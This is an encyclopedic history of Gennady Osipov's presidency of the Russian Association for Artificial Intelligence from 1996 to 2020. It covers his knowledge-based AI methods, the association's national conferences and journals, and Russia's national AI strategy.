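# Gennady Osipov's leadership of the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence, 1996–2020

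## How the association began and how Osipov came to lead it

Gennady Semyonovich Osipov (1948–2020) was a Russian computer scientist who worked on putting expert knowledge into computers. He spent most of his career in institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the state academy. From 1996 until his death on 7 July 2020, he was president of the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence (RAAI), the country's learned society for AI researchers and the successor to a Soviet association. He is a different person from the sociologist Gennady Vasilievich Osipov and from Yury Osipov, a former president of the Academy.

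The fullest account of Osipov's life is *Искусственный интеллект и когнитивное моделирование* ("Artificial intelligence and cognitive modelling"; Григорьев, Девяткин and colleagues, 2023), which eight of his students and colleagues wrote to mark what would have been his 75th birthday. It appeared in a journal he had once edited. Because it is a tribute, its praise calls for more caution than its dates and job titles.

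### What kind of body RAAI is

EurAI's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Society (RAAI)* describes RAAI as a public association for individuals whose professional work involves theoretical or applied research and development in AI. EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, is a federation of national AI societies that was called ECCAI until 2015.

A congress of the association elects its leaders. The congress held on 8 October 2025, during the national AI conference in St Petersburg, re-elected the president and chose a new Scientific Council with its own chairman, according to Samara University's *National AI Conference in St. Petersburg* (2025). EurAI's *RAAI*, which is older and undated, also lists a vice-president, who serves as the contact with the European federation, a secretary, and a Scientific Council of 21 people, most of them professors.

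The president therefore leads the association together with a council that he does not appoint. Osipov's work shows that the president can convene meetings and publish. Григорьев and colleagues credit him with running national conferences, public readings and a Moscow seminar under the association's name, and with editing its journal. As a society of individual members, the association has no laboratories to run and no state research budget to distribute. When Osipov directed research, he did so as an officer of academy institutes. By the same account, he was also acting on the academy's instructions when he helped draft the national AI strategy of 2019.

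The Soviet Union had an official state body for AI, but it was separate from RAAI, which has never been part of the state's scientific apparatus. The Academy of Sciences set up a scientific council on artificial intelligence in 1987, after lobbying by one of its members, Germogen Pospelov. In *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, the historian Kirtchik (2023) uses the academy's archives to show that Pospelov wanted the label "AI" recognised within Soviet science, at a time when the government had made computerisation a high priority. He sought this recognition while telling fellow academicians that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist".

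Companies also have their own organisation, AI Alliance Russia, which dates from 2019 and promotes the use of AI across industries. Unlike the alliance, RAAI admits researchers as individuals.

### Dmitry Pospelov and the Soviet association

Another Pospelov, Dmitry Aleksandrovich (1932–2019, according to his Math-Net.Ru entry), created the Soviet association. Tarasov (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, calls him the father of AI in the USSR and the creator and first president of the Soviet, now Russian, association. Valery Tarasov sat on RAAI's Scientific Council, so his description of Pospelov as the father of Soviet AI is a colleague's tribute. Kirtchik, who writes from outside the association, also places Dmitry Pospelov at the center of Soviet AI before 1987, though she treats Germogen as the main force in building its institutions.

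Pospelov's main idea was "situational management", which he developed from the mid-1960s and recast in the early 1970s as part of an AI programme. It was meant for large organisations and technical systems that nobody can describe completely in equations. The designer gives the computer a model of real situations rather than an exact formula, drawing on knowledge that is hard to formalise strictly, and the computer helps people manage the system. Kirtchik argues that this approach set Soviet AI apart because it dealt more with coordination and control than with the reasoning of a single mind, and because its practitioners kept their distance from purely statistical models of thinking. They also held that a computer imitating thought was still a tool.

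Tarasov instead sees Pospelov as a forerunner of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. He cites a 1982 book in which Pospelov proposed to study and model the human psyche so that technical systems could simulate it. The two readings are less opposed than they seem, since one can simulate the psyche for practical purposes without believing that the machine thinks. But the term "artificial general intelligence" came later, and Kirtchik's account fits the purpose of Pospelov's programme better.

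The association must have taken its Russian name around the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. All Andorra's *The world's first optoelectronic fuzzy controller was developed*, a profile of the Moscow researcher Alexey Averkin, places him on the council of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence from 1992. This is weak evidence for the date, because a profile written decades later could easily use the present name for an older body.

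### From Makhachkala to Pereslavl-Zalessky

Osipov came from Makhachkala, on the Caspian coast, where his father was an engineer and his mother taught Russian language and literature. He graduated in physics from Rostov State University in 1972, served a year in the signal troops, then returned to Makhachkala to work at its new computing centre. Григорьев and colleagues report that he soon headed a department, which eventually grew to 40 people, and that by the age of thirty he had worked on several problems of economic management. Pospelov's theory addressed problems of this kind. In 1982 Osipov defended his candidate's thesis, roughly equivalent to a PhD, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet academy in Moscow, with Pospelov as his supervisor.

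Two years later the academy's Program Systems Institute, newly opened in Pereslavl-Zalessky, a small town north-east of Moscow, invited him to run a laboratory. He kept working with Pospelov from there. His team regularly attended the AI conferences of the socialist countries, and he also worked in an international laboratory in Bratislava with AI specialists from several countries. Within a few years he was the institute's deputy director for research. His biographers credit him with making it one of the country's leading AI centres by the end of the 1980s, and the first national AI conference took place in Pereslavl-Zalessky in 1988.

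### A program that interviews an expert

Osipov worked there on knowledge-based AI, whose systems use explicit facts, concepts and rules, often taken from human experts, instead of learning mainly from data. The hard part was getting the knowledge out of the expert. A physician who recognises influenza in a minute may be unable to list the rules she uses. The usual solution was to have a "knowledge engineer" interview the expert and write up the answers in a form that a program could use.

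For this interview, Osipov borrowed the repertory grid, a psychological technique from George Kelly's theory of personal constructs. In its classic form, the interviewer names three things and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The answer reveals a distinction that the expert uses without noticing. Григорьев and colleagues describe how software took over the process of drawing out knowledge in what Osipov called direct knowledge acquisition.

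An invented and much simplified case shows the principle. A program has to tell apart influenza, the common cold and hay fever, and a physician sits at the keyboard. The program asks which two are alike. She types that influenza and colds are infections, while hay fever is an allergy. The program stores this and then compares the entries. Influenza and the cold now have exactly the same links, so nothing in the network could separate them, and that gap generates the next question: how does influenza differ from a cold? It starts suddenly, with a high fever, she replies, and a cold comes on slowly. The program goes on to ask whether each of these signs speaks against any of the other illnesses. After a few minutes it holds this:

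| Concept | Relation | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| influenza | is a kind of | infection |
| common cold | is a kind of | infection |
| hay fever | is a kind of | allergy |
| sudden onset | points to | influenza |
| high fever | points to | influenza |
| slow onset | points to | common cold |
| sudden onset | counts against | common cold |
| high fever | counts against | hay fever |

This is a small heterogeneous semantic network, the form of storage that Osipov proposed. A plain network consists of a set of concepts X and one relation, which is a list of pairs from X. A heterogeneous network has the same X but several relations, R₁, R₂ and so on, each with its own rules. For example, "is a kind of" passes properties down, so whatever holds for all infections holds for influenza, but "points to" does not.

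When a patient has a high fever that began suddenly, two links support influenza, one counts against a cold and one counts against hay fever. The program outputs "influenza" and can print those four links as its reasons. If it had stored only one relation, such as "has to do with", it would link fever to hay fever as strongly as to influenza.

The case also shows two weaknesses of such systems. An illness that the physician forgot to mention is missing from the program, and her mistakes become part of the network. A learning system might find patterns in patient records that no physician had described, but it would need thousands of records, and its reasoning would be much harder to understand.

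Osipov's real networks were far richer. He took the idea of mixed relations partly from a clinical test in which patients compare concepts, and partly from psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. His students say that he distinguished many more types of relation than psychologists use. His team turned the methods into two software technologies, SIMER+MIR and MIRACLE. Григорьев and colleagues count more than twenty applied systems built on them in the 1990s and 2000s, for tasks from medical diagnosis to steering a spacecraft as it docked with an orbital station. They do not say how well these systems performed compared with rival methods. In a programmatic article of 2001, Osipov called AI an experimental science in which the researcher compares a model's behaviour with the way a specialist solves the same problem, and then corrects the model. He thus used human experts both as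 a source for his models and as the standard for judging them. His school took up machine learning later, when his students trained programs on annotated texts to recognise the roles of words in a sentence.

### The election of 1996

Osipov earned the higher Russian doctorate in 1994 with a thesis on building knowledge bases. According to Григорьев and colleagues, the association elected him president in 1996 to succeed Pospelov; this report relies on their account for the year. They also say that he led RAAI for a quarter of a century, which rounds up the 24 years from 1996 to 2020.

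They give no reason for the change, but if their date is right, it came before Pospelov's severe accident and so was not caused by it. Alex Andrew, a guest from abroad at the celebration of Pospelov's 70th birthday in Moscow in February 2003, found him still in a wheelchair. In *Symposium honouring D.A. Pospeloc* (Andrew, 2003), he put the accident about four years earlier, or around 1999, when Osipov had already been president for some three years.

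Some accounts also give Osipov seven terms, without dates. That count seems to date from partway through his time in office. The national conferences took place every two years from 1988 to 2016. If the association already held its elections at them, as it did in 2025, the seventh election starting from 1996 would have been in 2008, and Osipov stayed in office until 2020.

The handover kept the association within one school of thought. RAAI and Moscow's Polytechnical Museum hosted the 2003 celebration, and the association's journal prepared a special issue of five papers for it. Osipov wrote the first, on the path from situational management to "applied semiotics", the study of how machines can use signs. He co-wrote another with Pospelov. Andrew could not follow the talks in Russian but got the impression of "a vigorous school of thought" around Pospelov.

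### Later posts, and RAAI after 2020

Osipov took on other roles during his presidency. He became a Fellow of the European federation in the late 1990s. In 2004 he moved to the academy's Institute for Systems Analysis in Moscow as deputy director for research, at the invitation of its director, Yury Popkov. The academy's Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control" founded the Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2018, and the institute credits Osipov with the idea and names him as its first director. For his last two years he therefore headed both the researchers' association and an academy institute devoted to AI, which gave him much more influence than the presidency alone could have.

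After Osipov's death the presidency passed to Vadim Borisov, who heads the department of computer engineering at the Smolensk branch of the Moscow Power Engineering Institute, a technical university. The Scientific Council remained for a time under Boris Kobrinskii, a colleague of Osipov's from the Federal Research Center. Kobrinskii and Roizenzon (2023), in *Pospelov Readings 2022*, list him as its chairman in December 2022. At the congress of October 2025 the members kept Borisov as president and elected Yury Vizilter to chair the council. Samara University describes Vizilter as head of AI and computer vision at the State Research Institute of Aviation Systems. Computer vision now relies mostly on learning from data, so his election put someone from outside the knowledge-based tradition in one of the association's two leading posts.

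RAAI remains a formal member of EurAI, the European federation, as it was under Osipov. Many European scientific bodies cut their ties with Russian institutions after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but EurAI still listed RAAI as a member in June 2026 and did not mention a suspension. The listing is weak evidence of active cooperation.

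## The national conferences and journals under Osipov

RAAI's main event is its national conference on artificial intelligence, called KII in Russian and the Russian Conference on Artificial Intelligence (RCAI) in English. The first was held in Pereslavl-Zalessky in 1988. According to RAAI's *Eighteenth Russian Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the conference took place every two years until 2018 and annually after that. The numbering fits this schedule, with Dubna in 2008 the eleventh conference and Moscow in 2018 the sixteenth, so the association seems not to have missed a meeting even around the end of the Soviet Union. Not counting 1996, the year of his election, twelve conferences took place during Osipov's presidency. He died three months before the next one, which was held in October 2020.

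The association held its congress during the conference in 2012, 2016 and 2025. The 2012 congress was due to elect officers, so members attending the conference could also vote on the leadership.

### Dubna, Belgorod and Smolensk

Osipov did not always run the conference himself. Vadim Stefanuk, of the academy's Institute for Information Transmission Problems, was both general chair and programme chair at Dubna, near Moscow, in the autumn of 2008. Stefanuk's (2009) survey, *Eleventh National Conference on Artificial Intelligence with International Participation (CAI-2008)*, summarises each of about a hundred papers to give readers a general idea of them, so it is more useful as a catalogue than as a judgement on the field. Its keywords range from knowledge engineering and expert systems to computational linguistics and searching the web by meaning. Neural networks, programs that learn from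 examples by adjusting the strength of many numerical connections, share one keyword with genetic algorithms.

Another keyword is the DSM method, a Russian speciality named after the Russian initials of the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Suppose all the patients who recovered on a drug share two features, and no patient who failed to recover has both. The program proposes those two features as the cause of recovery and uses them to predict new cases. Like Osipov's semantic networks, it can show a physician the reasons for its answer.

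RAAI's *Второе информационное письмо* ("Second information letter", 2012) gives the rules for the 2012 conference in Belgorod. Authors had to send a full text of at most eight pages by 31 May, and the programme committee was to reply by 30 June. The committee did not consider abstracts, and it warned that it might reject papers that had no bibliography or cited only their author's own work. Taking part cost 1,000 roubles, then about 30 US dollars.

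The conference also had an exhibition of software and robots, and a competition with categories for fundamental research, applied research, popular science and student work. Competitors e-mailed their entries to two addresses, one of which appears to have been Osipov's at the Institute for Systems Analysis. That institute was one of the conference's organisers, along with the academy's Institute of Control Sciences and a technical university in Belgorod.

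Mikheenkova and Druzhinina (2013) used the papers from Belgorod to review Russian AI research as a whole in *О состоянии и перспективах российских исследований в области искусственного интеллекта* ("On the state and prospects of Russian research in artificial intelligence"). The article's keywords cover reasoning, data mining, computational linguistics, fuzzy models, cognitive research and systems of many cooperating programs, but not neural networks. Maria Mikheenkova later sat on KII's programme committee, and Stefanuk had chaired the conference he surveyed, so both reviews come from inside the community.

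Osipov's part is clearest in 2016, when KII met in Smolensk. RAAI's *КИИ-2016. Программа конференции* ("Conference programme", 2016) lists about 130 talks in twelve sections and a seminar. Osipov was co-chair of the programme committee, under the academician Stanislav Vasilyev. With Vladimir Khoroshevsky he also chaired the section on text mining and the semantic web, which had 17 talks, more than any other. He gave a paper on how intelligent systems behave in an unpredictable environment and co-wrote another, with eight others, on TextAppliance, a system for searching and analysing large collections of text. The conference was advertised as having "international participation", but only one of the committee's 30 members worked abroad, in Minsk.

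### English proceedings from 2018

Until 2018 the association published its proceedings only in Russian, according to the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence's *RCAI 2021* (2021). Few foreign researchers could have read them. In 2018 the German publisher Springer published a volume of papers in English, which Osipov edited with Stefanuk and Sergei Kuznetsov of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Kuznetsov, Osipov and Stefanuk's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports 75 submissions, from which reviewers chose 22 full and 4 short papers.

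Three more Springer volumes followed, none with Osipov as an editor. The figures for them come from Kuznetsov and Panov (2019), Kuznetsov, Panov and Yakovlev (2020) and Kovalev, Kuznetsov and Panov (2021). The share accepted includes both full and short papers.

| Conference | Submissions | Full papers | Short papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Moscow | 75 | 22 | 4 | 34.7% |
| 2019, Ulyanovsk | 130 | 23 | 7 | 23.1% |
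| 2020, Moscow | 140 | 27 | 8 | 25.0% |
| 2021, Taganrog | 80 | 19 | 7 | 32.5% |

Submissions nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020, while the volume grew by only nine papers. The English proceedings had evidently become attractive, probably in part because the organisers promised indexing in Scopus, an international citation database whose listings counted in Russian academic careers at the time. The organisers asked for full papers of 12 to 15 pages, allowed each author at most two submissions, and had reviewers judge the papers blind.

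The percentages are a much weaker guide to how hard it was to speak at KII, because a paper that Springer's reviewers turned down could still appear elsewhere. A second volume, *Russian Advances in Artificial Intelligence 2020* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020), published selected papers from a separate track of the same conference. Borisov and Kobrinskii (2021) edited its successor, *Russian Advances in Artificial Intelligence at RCAI 2021*. The best papers in Russian went into another collection, according to the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute's *In anticipation of the Russian Conference on Artificial Intelligence (RCAI-2021)* (2021). The 140 submissions of 2020 may also include papers meant for the separate track, in which case the true acceptance rate for the Springer volume was higher than 25%.

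Most of the planning for the October 2020 conference took place before Osipov died. After two extensions, papers were due by 10 May, and the committee planned to announce its choices on 10 June, four weeks before his death. Osipov was general co-chair, under Igor Sokolov of the Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control". Sergei Kuznetsov and two researchers from Osipov's institute, Aleksandr Panov and Konstantin Yakovlev, were responsible for selecting papers. Of the 32 other members of their international programme committee, 12 worked outside Russia, in countries including France, Germany and Mexico. The committee at Smolensk four years earlier had been far less international, though the 2020 committee dealt with papers in English, for which foreign reviewers were easier to find.

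### How far KII followed the turn to neural networks

The conference's subjects can be compared with a timeline of AI by Yury Vizilter, the computer-vision specialist who now chairs RAAI's Scientific Council. In a plenary paper in the latest KII proceedings, *XXII Национальная конференция по искусственному интеллекту с международным участием* (2025), he dates the present period of AI from 2011. Convolutional neural networks, which are well suited to images, dominated until 2016. Several newer approaches spread between 2016 and 2020, including the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

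KII was slow to take up neural networks. In 2012 the organisers invited papers on 19 subjects, and neural networks were not among them, although machine learning was listed together with data mining. None of the twelve sections in 2016 was named after neural networks either. Six of the roughly 130 talks that year mentioned neural networks in their titles, counting one on "neuro-fuzzy" algorithms. Another six mentioned the DSM method or Mill's rules. One of the neural-network talks proposed CMAC, a design from the 1970s, as an alternative to the usual multilayer network for detecting attacks that flood a computer with traffic.

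By 2020, "neural network methods and neuroinformatics" was one of eleven subjects in the call for papers. It was therefore added while Osipov was president, but several years after the worldwide change. The older subjects remained. In the 2020 Springer volume, the editors placed a paper on designing a neural-network component in the session on fuzzy models, which handle statements that are true to a degree.

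The next year's papers, listed in dblp's *19th RCAI 2021* (2021), show the same mixture. Four of the 26 titles refer to neural networks, including one about training several agents to find their way across a grid that each sees only in part. Others deal with ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject), semiotic models and a diagnostic system built on medical knowledge. The change since 2016 looks modest, though counting titles probably understates the use of neural networks, because a paper that uses one to analyse text may not mention it in the title.

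The lectures from the association's fifth summer school, held at Dolgoprudny near Moscow in July 2019, suggest how its members accommodated the new methods. Osipov was the first-named editor of the published lectures. According to dblp's *5th RAAI Summer School 2019* (2019), the opening lecture, by Alexey Averkin, was on hybrid systems that combine fuzzy logic with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At least in this lecture, neural networks supplemented the older methods rather than replacing them. Another lecture dealt with motivation and emotion in "cognitive architectures", designs for a complete artificial mind.

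KII mostly shows what the association's own circle worked on, so this does not prove that Russian AI as a whole was equally slow. Russian specialists in deep learning could send their papers to the large international conferences, and had good reason to, since most of their colleagues would read them there.

### Readings, a seminar and two journals

Between conferences, the association kept its members in touch through public readings and a Moscow seminar on AI. Osipov's students credit him with running both. The readings are named after Dmitry Pospelov, Osipov's predecessor, and continued after Osipov's death. In December 2022 the association and the Federal Research Center held a two-day meeting for the 90th anniversary of Pospelov's birth. Kobrinskii and Roizenzon report that speakers presented developments of his ideas and newer trends in AI. That year's KII opened in Moscow the morning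 after the readings closed.

The association's own journal was *News of Artificial Intelligence*, which Osipov edited, according to his students. From 2008 the field also had an academy journal, *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making*. The association's 2020 conference page calls the academy journal RAAI's own scientific journal, an understandable confusion, since many of the same people worked in the academy's institutes, led the association and wrote for the journal.

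Osipov and three colleagues from the Federal Research Center, including Devyatkin, published *Possibilities of intellectual analysis of scientific texts* (2018) in the journal, an article on analysing scientific texts by building models of their content. The journal also printed Stefanuk's survey of the Dubna conference, which came out in English in 2010, and Tarasov's long essay on Pospelov. The journal thus became the main printed record of the association's activities, written mostly by the people who organised them.

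### The conference after Osipov

KII met every year until 2023. *XIX National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kobrinskii, Borisov and colleagues, 2022) describes the October 2021 meeting in Taganrog, which the association organised with the Federal Research Center and two universities. The twentieth conference was held in Moscow in December 2022 (Kobrinskii, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2023, *Twentieth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). The association returned to Smolensk for the twenty-first in October 2023 (Kobrinskii, Averkin and colleagues, 2024, *XXI National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). The next conference did not take place until October 2025, so the annual schedule that began under Osipov has lapsed at least once.

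By 2023, KII remained a meeting where researchers presented papers to one another, but it was not the most prominent AI conference in Russia. *ИИ шагает по планете* ("AI walks the planet"), an editorial in the journal *Ontology of Designing* reviewing that year's events, mentioned KII briefly. It covered AI Journey at greater length, a Moscow conference where President Putin spoke and promised to sign an updated national strategy.

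The twenty-second KII, held at ITMO University in St Petersburg from 6 to 10 October 2025, drew more than 280 participants. The programme committee accepted 102 of 138 papers (74%) for the main proceedings, which are mostly in Russian. This is about three times the acceptance rate for the 2020 Springer volume, which supports the view that the Springer figures measured entry to one selective book rather than to the conference.

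The subjects had moved further by then. One of the ten sections was for machine learning and neural networks, another covered text mining and large language models, and computer vision shared a section with robots. Knowledge engineering still came first in the list, and reasoning had its own section. According to Samara University, there were also round tables on using AI in business and on what AI will be like in 2035. In his plenary paper, Vizilter set out nine research priorities that a group of Russian experts had drawn up in 2024. Symbolic AI, the broad family to which Osipov's knowledge-based systems belong, was only one item within the eighth priority, on steps towards general AI.

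Foreign participation had shrunk. Besides Russian institutions, the proceedings list participants from one city each in Belarus, China, Uzbekistan and India. They also list Donetsk, in occupied Ukraine, without a country, as they do Russian cities. The programme committee had one member based abroad, in Mogilev, Belarus, much as in 2016. The 2021 volume appears to be the last that Springer published. In 2025 the St Petersburg Federal Research Center of the Russian Academy of Sciences, one of the conference's organisers, published the proceedings in three volumes.

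## What Osipov said about Russian AI research, its funding and the national strategy

In 2001 Osipov published an eleven-page programmatic article, "Artificial intelligence: the state of research and a look into the future", in *News of Artificial Intelligence*. Григорьев and colleagues quote a passage on method from it but nothing about research in Russia, so his view of the country's position at the time is unknown.

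### AI as an experimental science

Osipov saw AI as an experimental science, in which the researcher keeps correcting a model by comparing its results with a specialist's solutions. He said the corrections would improve the results "monotonically", with each version better than the last, only if the researcher began with reasonable representations and models.

An invented example shows why the starting point matters. A diagnostic program has one rule, that high fever means influenza, and it misdiagnoses a patient with pneumonia. The researcher adds a second rule, that high fever with a cough means pneumonia. The program now diagnoses this patient correctly but gets influenza patients who cough wrong, which it didn't do before. More patches may do more damage, because the problem is the form of the rules, which allows only one illness for each set of signs. If the program instead stores the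 evidence for and against each illness separately, the researcher can add information about pneumonia without changing most of what is stored about influenza.

Osipov took his starting points from the human sciences. An early example was his knowledge-acquisition software, which was based on the psychological interview. In his last decade he and his colleagues developed what they called a sign-based picture of the world, for robots and other systems that have to set their own goals. They drew on the psychologist Aleksei Leontiev and the logician Gottlob Frege, and gave each sign four components. A robot's sign for a cup would contain the name, an image for recognising a cup, a meaning (what people generally use cups for) and a personal sense (what this cup is good for in the robot's present task).

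Neural networks cast doubt on the condition he set. Their training follows much the same loop, in which an algorithm compares the network's answers with correct ones and adjusts the network to reduce the error. But the network usually starts from random numbers and a general design that contains no theory of medicine or language. Their success since about 2011 shows that a researcher with enough examples can do without much of the theory Osipov thought necessary. His advice holds up better where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases.

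Osipov's students have since combined the two approaches. Григорьев and colleagues report using large language models to approximate the meaning component of the sign, and they take this as evidence that Osipov's theory was ahead of its time. That reading is generous, because the models learned those meanings from text without the theory of signs.

### Paying for research in the 1990s

Research in Russia shrank in the 1990s, and many young scientists left the profession or the country. During this period Osipov set up an AI centre inside the Program Systems Institute in Pereslavl-Zalessky. Григорьев and colleagues call it the first in Russia. The centre quickly turned the results of basic research into working software, and spent the income from applied projects on exploratory research that no customer had ordered.

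The arrangement suited the technology because the centre's two software platforms were general tools for building knowledge-based systems, so work done for a medical customer could be reused for an engineering one. A new theoretical result could also improve the next product. The weakness was that exploratory work depended on a steady supply of customers, and ideas with no prospect of an application would have been hard to support. Григорьев and colleagues give no figures for the centre's income or for the share that went to research, so it is unclear whether applied work paid for most of the exploration or only supplemented the institute's state funding.

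Osipov ran one centre this way in a bad decade, which does not show that he wanted customers to fund Russian science in general. No statement has come to light about what he or RAAI asked of the state, or about what he thought of the risks of AI.

Osipov's mother and one of his sons had lived in Israel since the 1990s, and according to his biographers he could have worked there or in many other places. He never planned to leave Russia and, in a remark reported second-hand, called himself a patriot "not in words but in deeds".

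In later years the state, which already employed Osipov's group, also became its customer. The Zhukovsky Institute, a state aviation research centre, and the directorate that manages state scientific and technical programmes used the group's text-analysis systems, which included TextAppliance. The Russian Centre for Scientific Information also used them. It succeeded the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, which had been one of the country's main sources of research grants. Osipov's former students now work on state orders, grants and contracts with industry.

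### The defence ministry's conference of March 2018

In September 2017 President Putin said that the country that mastered AI would "get to rule the world". In March 2018 the defence ministry, the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences held a conference to encourage private companies and government agencies to work together on AI, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, told Mind Matters (2020) that the organisers wanted to find out how far AI had developed in the country. Russia had held its first national AI conference some thirty years earlier, but if Bendett is right, the organisers did not think they had a reliable picture of the field.

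The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called on civilian and military designers to join forces. Some were already doing so. The American Foreign Policy Council describes a project on AI and semantic data analysis led by the military-related United Instrument-Making Corporation. The academy and several universities took part.

The ministry's efforts produced a ten-point plan. According to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, the points include a consortium for AI and big data, a state system of AI education, a national centre for AI, war games and an annual conference. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, explains that the ministry's leaders had watched American and Chinese researchers accumulate breakthroughs and funding. They could not outspend these rivals, so they hoped to organise themselves better.

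None of the ten titles mentions RAAI, and it is unknown whether the association took part in the conference. The academy's role doesn't show that it did, because the two are separate bodies. Several of the points nevertheless concerned work RAAI had been doing for decades, such as bringing specialists together at a regular conference and teaching younger ones.

New funding was also possible. A version of the government's plan for digital technologies in 2019–21 appeared to set aside 287 million dollars for leading research centres and start-ups, the same amount for technology that was nearly ready for use, and 145 million for developing products, services and platforms. These sums covered digital technologies in general, so AI researchers could expect only part of them.

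### Two speeches in the autumn of 2018

On 22 October 2018 Osipov gave a talk, "Artificial intelligence and operations research", at a Moscow conference marking the centenary of the mathematician Yuri Germeyer. Operations research uses mathematics to find the best decision under given limits, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes. It overlaps with artificial intelligence in planning, which Osipov had worked on for years. Math-Net.Ru lists the talk in its video library without an abstract, and one cannot tell from the title what he thought either field should learn from the other.

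Igor Sokolov, an academician and the director of the Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control", where Osipov worked, gave a fuller statement on AI at a scientific session of the academy's general meeting. Osipov had also addressed that forum more than once. The talk was published as Sokolov (2019), *Theory and Practice of Application of Artificial Intelligence Methods*. Sokolov's views cannot be taken as Osipov's, but the text shows what the academy's members heard about AI less than a year before the national strategy.

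Sokolov described AI as a field that develops ways of solving complex problems for which nobody has an algorithm in advance. He illustrated this with systems of rules, in which each rule has the form

r = ⟨C, A, D⟩

where C is the condition for using the rule, A is the set of facts it adds and D is the set of facts it deletes. Suppose a robot has to move a crate from one room to another. The condition of one rule is that the robot and the crate are both in the first room and the door is open. When the program applies the rule, it deletes the facts that place them in the first room and adds facts that place them in the second. It goes on applying rules until it reaches the goal or has no usable rule left. The programmer supplies the rules and a general strategy for choosing among them, and the program finds the sequence of steps.

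Osipov openly acknowledged that when several rules fit the same situation, there is no exact method for choosing between them, so the program has to rely on rules of thumb. He also said that even in a fully predictable world, planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and that if the language for describing actions is rich enough, no algorithm can solve every planning problem.

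Much of the address drew on Osipov's work. Like Osipov in 2001, Sokolov called AI an experimental science. He gave five examples of AI in practice, and three came from Osipov and his students: docking a spacecraft, finding a path for an unmanned vehicle, and the Exactus search engines, which analyse texts by meaning. The other two were a NASA probe and a steelworks in Magnitogorsk, where machine learning had cut costs by an average of 5% a year. Osipov wrote or co-wrote five of the twenty works cited, and his students wrote two more.

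Sokolov also repeated a claim of Osipov's about interviewing experts, citing a 1990 conference paper by Osipov. Experts' accounts of their reasoning often have gaps and do not match what they do, a problem Sokolov called "cognitive defence". He said this defence "switches off" when an expert deals with a suitably designed program instead of a human interviewer. People may plausibly be less guarded with a machine, but a psychological claim needs more support than the word of the method's inventor.

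Sokolov's remarks on language have aged badly. He complained that many methods of text analysis ignore the linguistic nature of a text and use probabilities instead, and he wanted programs built on linguistic theory. Large language models have since achieved much more by learning to predict text from enormous quantities of examples. He mentioned neural networks only once in his address, in the steelworks example, and left them out of his closing list of promising directions. That list includes "knowledge machines", hybrid human-machine intelligence and intelligent dynamic systems, which were a speciality of Osipov's.

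### What Sokolov claimed for Russian research

Sokolov told the academy that Russia had traditionally focused mainly on fundamental research and had built up a serious body of it in AI. The state academies' programme of basic research and two grant-giving foundations funded this work. Most of the work took place in academy institutes, and some in leading universities.

*Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports his description of the funding. The state mostly led and paid for Russian science, and the country was among the world's ten largest spenders on research and development in 2018. Its population was also unusually educated, with 63% of people aged 25 to 34 holding a degree or similar qualification, against an average of 44% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures don't show how much good AI research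 Russia got from these resources.

To show the strength of Russian AI research, Sokolov listed fourteen research schools that he said were active, including Osipov's. Some belong to neighbouring subjects such as linguistics, brain research and economic modelling. The list included the school of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of machine learning theory, although he had moved to the United States around 1990 and did much of his best-known work there. It also included Dmitry Pospelov's school, nearly two decades after the accident that disabled him. The list shows that Russia had produced important ideas, but it is poor evidence that its AI research was strong in 2018. Sokolov did not compare Russian output with any other country's.

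Foreign observers were less impressed. Bendett wrote in the same year that Russia lacked a relevant high-tech culture, and in *The Outsider*, a report for the French Institute of International Relations, Nocetti (2020) described the country as an outsider in the race for AI. Both were writing about Russia's place in an international competition, in which companies, computing power and investment count for as much as scientific ideas, so a country with good theorists can still do badly.

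### The strategy of 2019 and its revision

Putin approved the national AI strategy on 10 October 2019. The only evidence that Osipov contributed to it is one sentence by Григорьев and colleagues, who do not credit him with any passage or proposal. He was one of many contributors, and the state-controlled bank Sberbank had a leading role in the drafting.

The strategy made support for scientific research the first of its main tasks, ahead of software, data, hardware, training and regulation. It promised long-term support for basic research and proposed to judge the results partly by how many articles Russian specialists published in leading international journals and how often other researchers cited them. It set no numerical targets for either.

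The national strategy's definition of AI resembles Sokolov's. It lists the search for solutions without a predetermined algorithm among AI's abilities, and the unknown algorithm was central to Sokolov's description. The resemblance may reflect the academy's influence, but the idea is common in textbooks, and nothing connects the wording to Osipov personally.

The strategy also departed from what Sokolov had told the academy, which was that serious researchers did not aim to reproduce human intelligence, at least for the time being. It included among the aims of basic research universal or "strong" AI, able to handle many kinds of task as a person does. Osipov's late work on goal-setting and the picture of the world was closer to this aim than Sokolov's remark was, which makes it even harder to guess which side he took in the drafting, if there were sides.

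Osipov died nine months after the strategy's approval. The final budget of the federal project for carrying it out, settled in late 2020, was about a third of the sum first proposed. In 2021 the government chose six AI research centres to receive grants. Only one, the Institute for System Programming, belonged to the academy, whose institutes Sokolov had presented as the main home of Russian AI research. The others were at universities and similar institutions, including the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, where a laboratory for cognitive dynamic systems had opened on Osipov's initiative in 2018.

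Putin signed a revised strategy in February 2024. Unlike the 2019 text, it covered large generative models, the technology behind chatbots, and it replaced many general aims with numerical targets for 2030. The computing power available for AI was to grow from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. Universities were to train 15,500 AI specialists a year, about five times as many as in 2022. These priorities reflect a kind of AI that needs huge amounts of data and computing, whereas Osipov had spent most of his career on systems that could run on modest machines using knowledge supplied by experts.

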